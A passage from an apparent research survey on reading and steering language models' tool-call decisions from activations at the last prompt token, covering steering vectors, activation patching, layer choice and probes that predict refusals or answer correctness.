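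Results were weaker in the multi-turn telecom conversations, where the model had between 16 and 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively. The researchers did the same with six other models, each with its own vector, using retail conversations for Mistral and Granite and telecom conversations for the rest.

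| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Part of the weakness may come from the vector's length, which the researchers did not adjust for these conversations. On the requests without action verbs, multiplying Granite's vector by 1.5 raised suppression from 35.5% to 88.5%. But length is unlikely to explain everything, because adding the vector in Qwen3-8B raised the marker's score by 19.42 on average, more than twice as much as on the coding prompts, yet 30% of the turns still began with text. A change of domain doesn't explain Qwen3.5-4B's figure, the lowest in the table, because that model's vector came from telecom conversations.

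All of these tests look only at the first generated token. They do not check whether an induced call names a suitable tool or has valid arguments, so the figures measure only control over starting a call.

### A second case outside tool use

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) found a similar movement towards the final token in a task without tools. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to fill a blank with "able" or "unable". The answer is "able" in "He slept well last night, so he was ___ to run this morning", but changing "so" to "yet" makes it "unable".

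They copied activations from one version of a sentence into the other and measured the change in LD, the difference between the scores of the two answers:

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it moved LD all the way to its value for the other sentence. For example, if LD is 4 for the original sentence, −4 for the other one and 0 after the copy, NLD is (0 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.5.

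In the 32-layer Llama model, copying the activation at "so" or "yet" changed the answer only in early to middle layers. At the final token, copying in the early layers had little effect, and the answer flipped around layer 15. The test set had only 30 hand-checked examples, and the researchers copied activations only for those the model answered correctly.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also conclude that swaps in higher layers cannot reverse the answer, because those layers only pass on a finished decision. This can be true of swapping one layer's attention output, but not of swapping the whole residual stream at the final token, because replacing that state after the last layer replaces all the next-token scores. As with the tool-call experiments, the useful finding is the earliest layer at which swapping the final token's state reverses the answer.

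Some evidence suggests that the choice between tools moves in the same way. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports swapping the output of a middle attention layer at the last prompt token between requests that needed different tools. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, this restored about 0.4 of the gap between the two tools' first-token scores. Some of the information about which tool to use therefore reaches the last token through attention in the middle of the network.

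### Three output formats

How much the next token reveals depends on how the model has to write its calls.

| Format | What the next token reveals | What a reading at the last prompt token provides |
|---|---|---|
| A special token opens the call | Whether the model calls a tool | The call decision, just before the model outputs it |
| The prompt already contains the start of a JSON call | Which tool the model calls, if the names begin with different tokens | The choice of tool |
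| The model writes prose before any call | The first word of the prose | A forecast of a later decision |

Qwen3, Mistral and Granite models have a special token for opening a tool call, though each family uses a different one. If any call must come at the start of the response, the next-token probabilities already show whether the model will make one, so a probe trained only to predict the call adds little. Reading the activation is still useful for studying how the decision forms, changing it, or predicting a different label, such as whether the model needs the tool. If the model writes a sentence before calling a tool, a rule that checks only the first token will count that turn as "no call".

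The second format already commits the model to calling a tool, so only its choice of tool can be read. The synthetic tests in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* start the model's answer with the opening of a JSON object and the key "tool", so the model writes a tool name next. To predict that name, the researchers averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then compared a new request's activations with each average by cosine similarity. The predicted tool is the one with the closest average.

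The gap between the two closest averages also helped to identify wrong calls. On a public function-calling benchmark, it distinguished wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for the difference in probability between the two best first tokens. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are uncertain. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the correct tool about as well as the activations did. The tool label read at this token may therefore partly reflect the topic of the request.

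In many agent designs, the model writes prose before it calls a tool. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), for example, the prompts tell the agent to write brief reasoning and then a JSON object with the tools it has selected. The first token after the prompt is then an ordinary word, and the probability of a tool-call marker there indicates almost nothing about what will follow. A probe at the last prompt token may still predict the outcome, but it has to do so before the model has written any of that prose.

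Models don't always call a tool, even after saying they will. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested models that were told to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Two Llama models wrote that they would use one but then produced almost no valid calls. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% in the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% in the larger one. The need probe still worked on these models, but predicting calls from its score in this setting would have been wrong on most of the tasks that needed a tool.

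### Finding the right index

The following steps find the last prompt token in most open-weight models.

1. Render the conversation and the tool list with the model's own chat template, and include the header that opens the assistant's turn. In the Transformers library, the option is called `add_generation_prompt`. Use the same reasoning setting as the agent, since switching reasoning off can add an empty block after the header.
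2. Add any text that the software writes at the start of the model's answer, such as a JSON opening or a steering sentence. The last token of that text is now the last prompt token, and a probe trained without it may not work there.
3. Convert the text to tokens without letting the tokenizer add another start-of-text token, because the template often includes one already.
4. Use the attention mask to find the last real token. The mask $m$ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding (filler that makes all prompts in a batch equally long), so the index is $t^* = \max\{t : m_t = 1\}$.
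5. Print the token at $t^*$ and the ten before it, for several prompts.
6. Compute the next-token scores from the final-layer activation at $t^*$. The highest-scoring token should match the first token the model generates under greedy decoding. As Kazei notes, the last hidden state that Transformers returns is already normalised, so this check should not normalise it again.

For example, here is the end of the Qwen3-8B prompt that asks the model to "save" the function in solve.py, with reasoning off. Negative positions count back from the end.

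| Position | Token | Source |
|---|---|---|
| −10 and earlier | The request and everything before it | System text and user's message |
| −9 | Marker that closes a turn | Template |
| −8 | Line break | Template |
| −7 | Marker that opens a turn | Template |
| −6 | The word "assistant" | Template |
| −5 | Line break | Template |
| −4 | Marker that opens the reasoning block | Template |
| −3 | Blank line | Template |
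| −2 | Marker that closes the reasoning block | Template |
| −1 | Blank line | Template |

The right place to read the decision is position −1, the last prompt token. After it, the model generates the tool-call marker if the verb is "save" and ordinary text if the verb is "explore". Code that looks for the word "assistant" and takes the line break after it would read position −5 instead. That line break is the last prompt token when reasoning is on, but with reasoning off, as it is here, four more tokens follow it.

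Padding causes a similar error. Suppose a batch contains one prompt of 412 tokens and another of 380. If the software pads on the left, position −1 is the last prompt token for both. If it pads on the right, position −1 of the shorter prompt is the last of 32 padding tokens, and the last prompt token is at index 379, counting from zero. The mistake can go unnoticed because the padding tokens can attend to the prompt before them, so a probe trained on their activations may still score well above chance.

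## Choosing the layer

After choosing the last prompt token, researchers still have to choose a layer. In a 36-layer model, that token has a starting vector and 36 later states, one after each layer, and a method that reads the decision from one of them may fail on another.

The starting vector represents only the token itself, usually a line break or another piece of the chat template. In the early layers, attention has added little information from the request. The middle layers combine the request with the tool descriptions and the rest of the context, and the late layers turn the result into scores for the next token. Models differ in where these changes happen, so a layer number that works for one model is only a starting point for another.

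### What changes with depth

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed next-token predictions through the layers of four open-weight models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that applies a learned correction to each layer's state before the output weights:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)$$

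Training chooses the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the resulting probabilities come as close as possible to the final layer's.

After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues describe them as statistical guesses by the model. They may equally come from the lens, because a lens that gets no useful information from a state does best by predicting common words, and $b_\ell$ alone can produce those predictions. In either case, the first layers contain little information about what comes next.

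An agent choosing between a call and an answer has only a few options, so the researchers' tests with fixed answers are closer to its situation. These included exam questions with four options (MMLU) and sentiment questions answered "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers reached the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the network, and the choice between them developed in the second half. On the sentiment task, the lens favoured "positive" in Pythia, on average, until the last layer. A lens reading from the middle of the network can therefore identify the permitted answers but still be wrong about which one the model will give.

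The researchers checked this split without the lens. They took the state at the position that generates the answer to a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they copied it in an early layer, Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D, because the later layers could still read the exam question. When they copied it in a layer past a transition near the middle of the network, Pythia answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

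None of these tasks involves tools, but *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for the choice between tools. The researchers took two requests of equal length that needed different tools and copied the state at the last prompt token from one run into the other. They measured how much this restored the difference between the scores of the two tools' first tokens. The table gives averages over 16 to 24 pairs per model, at depths within two percentage points of those shown.

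| Relative depth | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 50% | 31% | 11% | 2% | 4% | 68% |
| 60% | 76% | 79% | 14% | 23% | 72% |
| 70% | 87% | 84% | 70% | 78% | 83% |
| 80% | 90% | 87% | 83% | 89% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 40% of the depth, the state at the last prompt token had almost no influence on the choice of tool in four of the five models. By 70%, it accounted for most of the choice in all five. This change happens early in Llama and late in the Qwen models. In Qwen 3 8B, the restored share jumps from 23% to 78% within two layers. Gong and colleagues found that the call direction grows most sharply in almost the same layers of that model, although they studied whether the model calls a tool, not which one it chooses.

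Early in the network, the information that decides the tool is still at the request's tokens. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, swapping the feed-forward outputs at the tokens where two requests differed restored 0.34 of the score difference. The same swap at the last prompt token restored nothing. A probe at the last token can still do well this early because a little information about one word is enough to separate two classes of prompt, as happened with Gong and colleagues' verbs at layer 1.

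Gupta and colleagues also found that when the answer to a factual question had two or three tokens, as "New York City" does, the first token reached the top of the lens's ranking at a much later layer than the others. If tool calls behave the same way, the first token of a call would need more layers than the tokens that follow it.

### A label that fades before the output

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at the final prompt token of 21 models. These were six transformers, nine state-space or similar recurrent models, and six hybrids of the two. The recurrent models compress earlier tokens into a running state instead of attending to them.

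The probes had to identify where in the prompt the answer was. In the first task, the model had to return the value of one key from a prompt containing 35 key–value pairs. That key could be at any of 11 positions, so chance accuracy was 9.1%. In the second task, one of 13 documents contained the answer, which could be at any of seven positions, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

The probe's accuracy peaked before the output layer in all 42 combinations of 21 models and two tasks. The peak lay between one third and two thirds of the way through the network in 35 of the 42, and in nine of the 12 that used transformers. The table shows four of the transformers and one hybrid, with the peak layer in brackets.

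| Model | Key–value task, peak | Key–value task, final layer | Document task, peak | Document task, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 89.7% (12 of 24) | 62.1% | 65.0% (9 of 24) | 29.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.8% (15 of 32) | 85.9% | 63.9% (11 of 32) | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0% (10 of 32) | 99.8% | 75.8% (15 of 32) | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% (45 of 64) | 99.7% | 82.0% (55 of 64) | 77.0% |
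| Qwen3.5-2B (hybrid) | 97.2% (16 of 24) | 87.3% | 65.4% (15 of 24) | 53.2% |

The count overstates the support for reading in the middle. When accuracy barely changes with depth, as in Llama on the key–value task, the position of the peak means very little. In Qwen2.5-32B, by far the largest model in the study, both peaks came more than two thirds of the way through the layers, and the final layer was nearly as good.

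The best layer also depends on the label. A model needs the answer's location to find the answer, but once it has copied the answer to the last token, the output no longer depends on the location being readable. If the next token opens a tool call, the final layer has to separate calls from text, so there is no similar reason for a probe of the decision to call a tool to lose accuracy in the late layers. The need for a tool is more like the answer's location, since the model can work it out and then not act on it. Ghasemabadi and colleagues' labels also describe what the model should do, and a middle layer beat the final one by about four points on them.

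The spread of the token vectors at each depth was a poor guide to choosing a layer in Hoang and colleagues' experiments, although it can be measured without training probes. On the key–value task, Mamba2-2.7B and its hybrid version with attention, Mamba2Attn-2.7B, kept a similar share of their peak spread at the output (10.0% and 11.7%), but final-layer probes found the answer's location 55.1% of the time in the first model and 90.8% in the second.

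### Tool vectors

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* has the most detailed comparison of layers for tool use. The prompt already opens the JSON call, so the next token begins a tool's name. Each tool $i$ has a tool vector $\bar h_i$, an average that the researchers compare with a new request by cosine similarity. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add a scaled difference between the two vectors, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$, once, at the last prompt token. The model then generates the rest of the call as usual.

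The method needs one pass through the model for each example request and no training. In the main steering experiment, the researchers applied the edit at the last layer with $\alpha = 0.7$. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of the 15 tools, each on a request they had not used to compute the tool vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the edited call contained the target's full name for 56–78% of pairs, which is the success rate given earlier. Without the edit, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs.

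These percentages look different once one takes the tools' names into account. Because a last-layer edit changes only the first token, it cannot switch between the four "get" tools, such as get_weather and get_news. This limits how many pairs can switch:

- The other 11 tools can each be reached from all 14 alternatives, which gives 11 × 14 = 154 pairs.
- A request for one of those 11 tools can reach only one "get" tool. Whichever one the edit aims for, the first token is the same, and so is the name the model goes on to write. This adds 11 pairs.

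The ceiling is therefore 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%, and the three strongest models reached 161 to 163. Renaming the tools so that every name began with a different token raised the number of switched pairs from 119 to 187 in Gemma 3 4B, from 150 to 188 in Qwen 3 4B and from 125 to 165 in Llama 3.1 8B. An edit in a middle layer could in principle exceed the ceiling, since later tokens can attend to it. But with the original names, steering switched at most 150 pairs at any of the eight depths tested in these three models.

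Steering was less reliable on real tools. In the same eight models, it produced the target's full name in 47–77% of pairs for a set of airline tools, 10–77% for retail tools and 23–37% for ToolBench, a collection of public APIs. The ToolBench list had five domains of three APIs each, and the APIs in a domain shared a first token. In Gemma 3 4B, steering reached the right domain in 29 of 30 pairs but the right API in only 12. A direction built from the average of each domain gave the same hits and misses. Steering also failed on near-synonyms such as send_email and send_message, whose vectors are almost parallel.

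### Testing tool vectors against the output weights

Steering could succeed without affecting how the model chooses a tool. The output weights contain a direction for every token, and adding the direction for "translate" to the final state raises that token's score regardless of the request. If tool vectors did only this, they would just be editing the output indirectly.

To test this, the researchers compared several directions at eight depths, always adding a vector of the same length. One was the difference between the two tool vectors, and another was the difference between the output weights for the two tools' first tokens. They also removed the part of the tool-vector difference that lies along the output weights and rescaled the remainder to full length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs switched with the renamed tools.

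| Model | Layer (relative depth) | Tool-vector difference | Without its output-aligned part | Output weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 (48%) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| | 20 (61%) | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| | 23 (70%) | 170 | 101 | 203 |
| | 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21 (60%) | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| | 24 (69%) | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| | 28 (80%) | 183 | 147 | 175 |
| | 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 |
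| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 (39%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | 16 (52%) | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| | 19 (61%) | 121 | 110 | 72 |
| | 22 (71%) | 160 | 130 | 197 |
| | 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 |

A random vector of the same length never switched more than three pairs. The tool-vector difference outperforms the output weights by the most at layer 20 in Gemma, 24 in Qwen and 16 in Llama, which the researchers call the peak layers. Closer to the output, the output weights outperform the tool-vector difference, and at the last layer the output weights alone switch every pair.

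The researchers then ran a stricter version of the test on the original names, removing the part of the vector along the output weights of all 15 tools. At the peak layers, 92–100% of the switches remained (91 of 91 in Gemma, 112 of 122 in Qwen and 52 of 54 in Llama). At the last layer, the number of switched pairs fell from 120 to 1 in Gemma, from 148 to 2 in Qwen and from 126 to 0 in Llama.

The last-layer result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of the output. After the last layer, these models only rescale the state and multiply it by the output weights. If $u_v$ is the output direction for token $v$, including the fixed weights of the final normalisation, and $r(h)$ is the root-mean-square size of the state, the score is

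$$z_v = \frac{u_v^\top h}{r(h)}$$

If we add a vector $d_\perp$ that is perpendicular to $u_v$ for the first token of every tool, the numerator doesn't change, because $u_v^\top d_\perp = 0$. The denominator changes by the same factor for every tool, so at this point their order stays the same. In a middle layer, however, $d_\perp$ still has to pass through attention and feed-forward networks, which can turn it into a difference along the output directions.

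An older abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, instead places the causal effect along one direction, the output weights for the target tool's first token. A vector along that direction switched 93–100% of calls, while the remainder "leaves the choice almost untouched". The abstract does not name a layer, but its figures match the last-layer test in the current version of the paper, where the finding holds and the arithmetic explains it. At the peak layers, the remainder produces nearly all of the effect. The depth comparison shows that tool vectors in the middle of the network contain substantially more than the next token, though someone who had read only the older abstract could reasonably conclude otherwise.

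Even at the last layer, "one direction" needs qualifying. The part of the tool-vector difference that lies along the target's output weights is short. At its original length, it switched at most 7% of pairs with $\alpha$ at 0.7, and 13–57% in a separate run with $\alpha$ at 1. It switched 93–100% only after the researchers scaled it up to the length of the whole vector.

The depth comparison is limited because the researchers chose the peak layers using the same requests they scored, although tool vectors still outperformed the output weights at those layers when they held out different requests. A more serious objection is that a middle layer may encode the upcoming tool name in a form that the output weights don't match. The tool vectors' better performance would then show only that the name is encoded differently at that depth, not that the vectors represent the tool itself.

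Patching gives some independent support. The researchers took the difference between the states of two requests and copied only its component along the tool-vector difference. Across five models, copying the full state difference restored at least a fifth of the score difference at 29 layers. At those layers, the component alone had 30–84% of the full copy's effect. In Qwen 3 8B at layer 24, the full copy restored 78% of the score difference and the component restored 61%. The rest of the state difference also had an effect, so a tool vector captures much, but not all, of what the model uses to choose a tool.

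### Three meanings of "best layer"

The "best layer" in a paper may be the layer where a label is most readable, the layer where patching changes the action, or the layer where steering works best. The tool-vector experiments include all three measurements for Gemma 3 4B, and the best layer is not the same for all three.

| Measurement | Layer 17 | Layer 22 | Layer 33 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests whose tool the cosine reading identifies | 68% | 62% | 55% |
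| Score difference restored by patching | 31–32% (layers 16 and 18) | 79–87% (layers 21 and 23) | 100% |
| Calls switched by steering | 0% | 41% | 44% |

The reading row uses a public function-calling benchmark, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The other two rows use simpler synthetic requests, so the trends along each row can be compared but the percentages can't. The model's choice of tool is easiest to read at layer 17, where steering has no effect.

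At layer 17, the state contains information about the request, possibly little more than its topic, that a decoder can use to identify the tool. But an edit at that layer has to compete with information the last token continues to draw from the request in the 16 layers above. No layers follow the last one, so an edit there avoids this competition. The last layer's state also has to produce the next token, which may be why the tool's identity is harder to read there by cosine similarity.

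Each meaning calls for a different way of choosing the layer:

- **Predicting the action.** The relevant measure is how well the decoder predicts the chosen label on new data. Whether the model uses the information at that layer doesn't matter.
- **Locating the decision.** The layer where patching has its largest effect is usually the last one, simply because the last state fixes the next token. When the researchers replaced the state for a weather request with the state for a greeting, the effect was largest at or near the last layer in 11 of 12 models. The first layer at which patching reliably changes the action is more informative.
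- **Controlling the action.** Steering often works about equally well over a range of late layers. In Gemma 3 4B with the renamed tools, it switched 184 pairs at 79% of the depth, 192 at 91% and 187 at the last layer. An earlier layer in that range leaves more of the network to carry the edit to later tokens.

Even for steering alone, the right layer can depend on whether the aim is to start tool calls or stop them. Gong and colleagues' vector could start every call one layer earlier than it could stop every call.

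### What a layer number refers to

Layer numbers in different papers can differ by one for the same model, depending on whether a state is numbered by the layer it is about to enter (block input) or the one it has just left (block output). Code usually counts layers from zero, so a 36-layer model has layers 0 to 35. In the Transformers library, the first entry of the `hidden_states` list is the starting vector from before any layer, so the output of layer 0 is at index 1.

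For a 36-layer model, the systems line up as follows.

| State | Block-input number | Block-output number | Entry in `hidden_states` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0 | none | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After 24 layers | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| After 25 layers | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| After all 36 layers, before the final normalisation | none | 35 | none |
| After the final normalisation | none | none | 36 |

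Gong and colleagues use block-input numbers, so their layer 24 in Qwen3-8B is the state after 24 layers. The tool-vector experiments use block-output numbers, so the same state is layer 23 there. Hoang and colleagues save one more state than the model has layers, starting with the embedding, as the Transformers library does.

Relative depth doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* lists the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 of a 34-layer model, as 100% of the depth in one table and 97% in another. The first figure divides 33 by 33 and the second divides it by 34. Counting the layers that have already run gives one answer under every system:

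$$\text{relative depth} = \frac{\text{layers completed before the reading}}{\text{layers in the model}}$$

For a block-input number $\ell$ this is $\ell/L$, and for a block-output number it is $(\ell+1)/L$.

Being off by one layer is harmless where the results change slowly between layers, but not where the decision is forming. Gong and colleagues' call vector stopped every call when applied at layer 24, but left 12% of them when applied at layer 23. Someone who applied it one layer too early would see most calls stop and might conclude that the vector could not stop them all.

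Patching can check the layer numbering. Copying the raw state after the last layer from one run into another must reproduce the first run's next-token scores exactly. If it doesn't, the code is probably patching the wrong state.

### Layers used in published experiments

The next table converts the layers from the two tool-calling studies to the same measure, using the total number of layers in each model's configuration. The last row covers activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations inserted into their input.

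| Model | Purpose | Layers completed | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Start or stop a call | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Start or stop a call | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Start or stop a call | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | Start or stop a call | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Start or stop a call | 35 of 40 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Start or stop a call | 31 of 32 | 97% |
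| Qwen3.5-9B | Start or stop a call | 31 of 32 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Switch tools (peak layer) | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Switch tools (peak layer) | 21 of 34 | 62% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Switch tools (peak layer) | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Any model with an activation oracle | Answer questions about an activation | 9, 18 and 27 in a 36-layer model | 25%, 50% and 75% |

The first seven rows, from Gong and colleagues, don't support a fixed rule that the decision to call a tool occurs between the middle and the final third. Only Mistral and Qwen3-8B fit that rule, and Qwen3-8B is right at the boundary. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the largest of the seven models has the earliest layer.

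The decision may form earlier than the layer listed in this table, because once the state at the last prompt token is enough to determine the call, copying it at a later layer will usually work too. In the two Qwen3.5 models, only one layer remains after the edit. Copying the state there produced a call on 99% of analysis prompts in the smaller model and on all of them in the larger one, but an edit that close to the output should control the next token anyway. A similar result in Mistral, with 15 layers still to run, is much stronger evidence that the model had already made its decision.

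Qwen3-4B is the only model in this table with a layer from both studies. Its layer for starting or stopping a call is at 72% of the depth, and its peak layer for switching tools is one layer earlier, at 69%. The two results agree closely, although they measure different things. The peak layer is where tool vectors have their largest lead over the output weights, not where they switch the most calls.

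## The last prompt token before a final response

After a tool returns its result, the prompt ends with the same chat template token as it did before the call, so the same code finds both positions.

The context now includes the earlier call and the tool's result, and the last prompt token can attend to both. The model may still call another tool, so a call probe remains useful here. But no special token marks the start of a final response. A turn is a final response only if it ends without a call, so if the format allows prose before a call, software can't identify a final response with certainty until the model stops writing.

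If the model does answer, the next token usually reveals little about the answer. A reply that begins "The temperature in Paris is" has the same first word whether it then gives the tool's figure of 22°C or a different one. The rest of the reply may be hundreds of tokens long and, as with the later tokens of a call, the model doesn't have to work them out in advance.

Several studies have tested whether it does so anyway. Nearly all used single questions without tools, so they show what a model can represent before it answers, but not how a tool result in the context affects that representation.

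### Refusals and confabulations

Refusals resemble tool calls more than other answers do, because they often open with a standard phrase. Kazei used a probe on the last prompt token to predict whether a small model would refuse a question or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). The 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. On the 549 refusals and wrong answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.944, and its accuracy rose through the layers and peaked at the last one.

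Some of that score comes from the wording of the questions. All 147 refusals came from questions about events after the training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. Kazei therefore trained classifiers on the question alone, using its words, length, year, subject and expected difficulty, and measured how far the probe beat the best of them. The margin was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was only 2.2, within the variation between test splits. On two public sets of trivia questions, however, Llama's margin was 18 to 25 points.

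Steering showed that this state controls little of the answer. Adding a vector at the last prompt token made Qwen3-1.7B open with a refusal phrase every time, but only about a third of those answers were refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Forcing the opening words without changing any activation gave the same result, as expected given how late in the network the steering edit was. Gemma completed 87% of its refusals when the added vector was longer than the state vector, and 30–40% when it was shorter.

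Steering Qwen3-1.7B in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact. The vector therefore affects whether the model attempts an answer but not which facts it can recall.

### Whether the answer will be correct

Correctness is harder to read than refusal, because correct and incorrect answers can begin with the same words. On Kazei's questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the question-only classifiers by 2.4 points overall but trailed them by 2.5 points on obscure facts. Both differences are within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's margin was 21 to 25 points on the public trivia questions. The probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was trained on one question set and tested on another. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it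 would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether six larger models would answer trivia questions correctly, using 6,557 questions for training and testing. They read the activation at the first output position, which is at most one token after the last prompt token, and classified it with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The table compares the random forest's accuracy with that of two baselines: always guessing the more common outcome, and asking the model how confident it is after it has answered.

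| Model | More common outcome | Model's stated confidence | Activation at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

Accuracy is about 75% across models, but the gain over guessing ranges from 5 points in Gemma to more than 21 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama 3 8B, asking the model worked better than reading its activations. Neither baseline, guessing or asking the model, measures how much the question's wording predicts by itself. In Qwen3-1.7B, comparing against the wording alone removed most of the correctness signal.

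*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe at the last prompt token that predicts whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, but the probe may also be picking up other signs of a hard task, such as the topic.

### An answer the model represents but does not give

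Ding and Zhang's yes/no questions are unusual because the first token is the whole answer. One prompt stipulates that smoking prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5-7B outputs "No" when the evidence in the prompt supports "Yes", yet a linear probe at the last prompt token recovers "Yes".

On 80 questions of this kind, the eight models gave the supported answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time, but the probe almost always recovered it. The researchers trained the probe and chose its layer using only questions in which the evidence agreed with common sense, so it had not learned from the conflicting ones. Training on shuffled labels lowered its accuracy by 30 to 36 points.

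This probe predicts the correct answer, so it is a poor guide to what the model will write. If the model answers half the questions correctly and the probe 97%, the two can agree on at most 53% of them. The next-token scores at the same position show directly which answer the model is about to write.

Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses this information. They measured how much Qwen2.5-7B's next-token probabilities changed when a question swapped cause and effect. Removing the probe-related direction at layer 27 reduced that change by 96.3% on 30 commonsense pairs. Removing a comparable direction derived from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random one had almost no effect. But adjusting the state along the probe-related direction, instead of removing it, shifted accuracy on the conflicting questions by at most 2.5 points.

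Copying the whole layer-27 state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. Layer 27 is the last or second-to-last layer of this 28-layer model, so the copied state largely determines the next token. The result shows that copying transferred the other question's answer, but it isn't evidence that the model was close to giving the right answer itself.

A smaller gap of the same kind appears in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which compares probes with models' own judgements of whether a proposed answer is valid. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of cases, but the published figures imply the reverse in 16%. So when a probe and an output disagree, the model has not always failed to express what it represents.

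### Judgements of responsibility and blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, chose a different token position. They asked models to rate the responsibility or blame of a person in a story as "high", "medium", "low" or "no". In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to shell, and the platoon leader knowingly picks the one with workers inside. Probes had to identify five things about each person: whether they acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could prevent it, and had a duty to prevent it.

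For each response, the researchers located the verdict and read the activation that predicts it. If the verdict is the first thing the model writes, that activation is at the last prompt token. If the model first writes "The platoon leader's responsibility is", they read the activation at "is", several tokens later.

The position just before the verdict is better for studying what shapes the verdict, because the state there produces it directly, while the last prompt token is better for a forecast that software can act on. Yu and colleagues found that probes could identify some of the five properties, and that pushing the activation along the probes' directions moved verdicts the way psychological theory predicts for people. To reduce the chance that a probe was recognising a familiar plot, they tested the probes on types of story not seen in training. They took these results just before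 the verdict, so the results don't establish that the same properties are readable at the last prompt token when other text comes between that token and the verdict.

### How much of the answer the model represents in advance

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made the broadest case that models represent their answers early. They trained small nonlinear probes on the activations that produce the first response token, in eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had to predict properties that the first token can't reveal:

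- how long the response would be, and how many steps a solution would have
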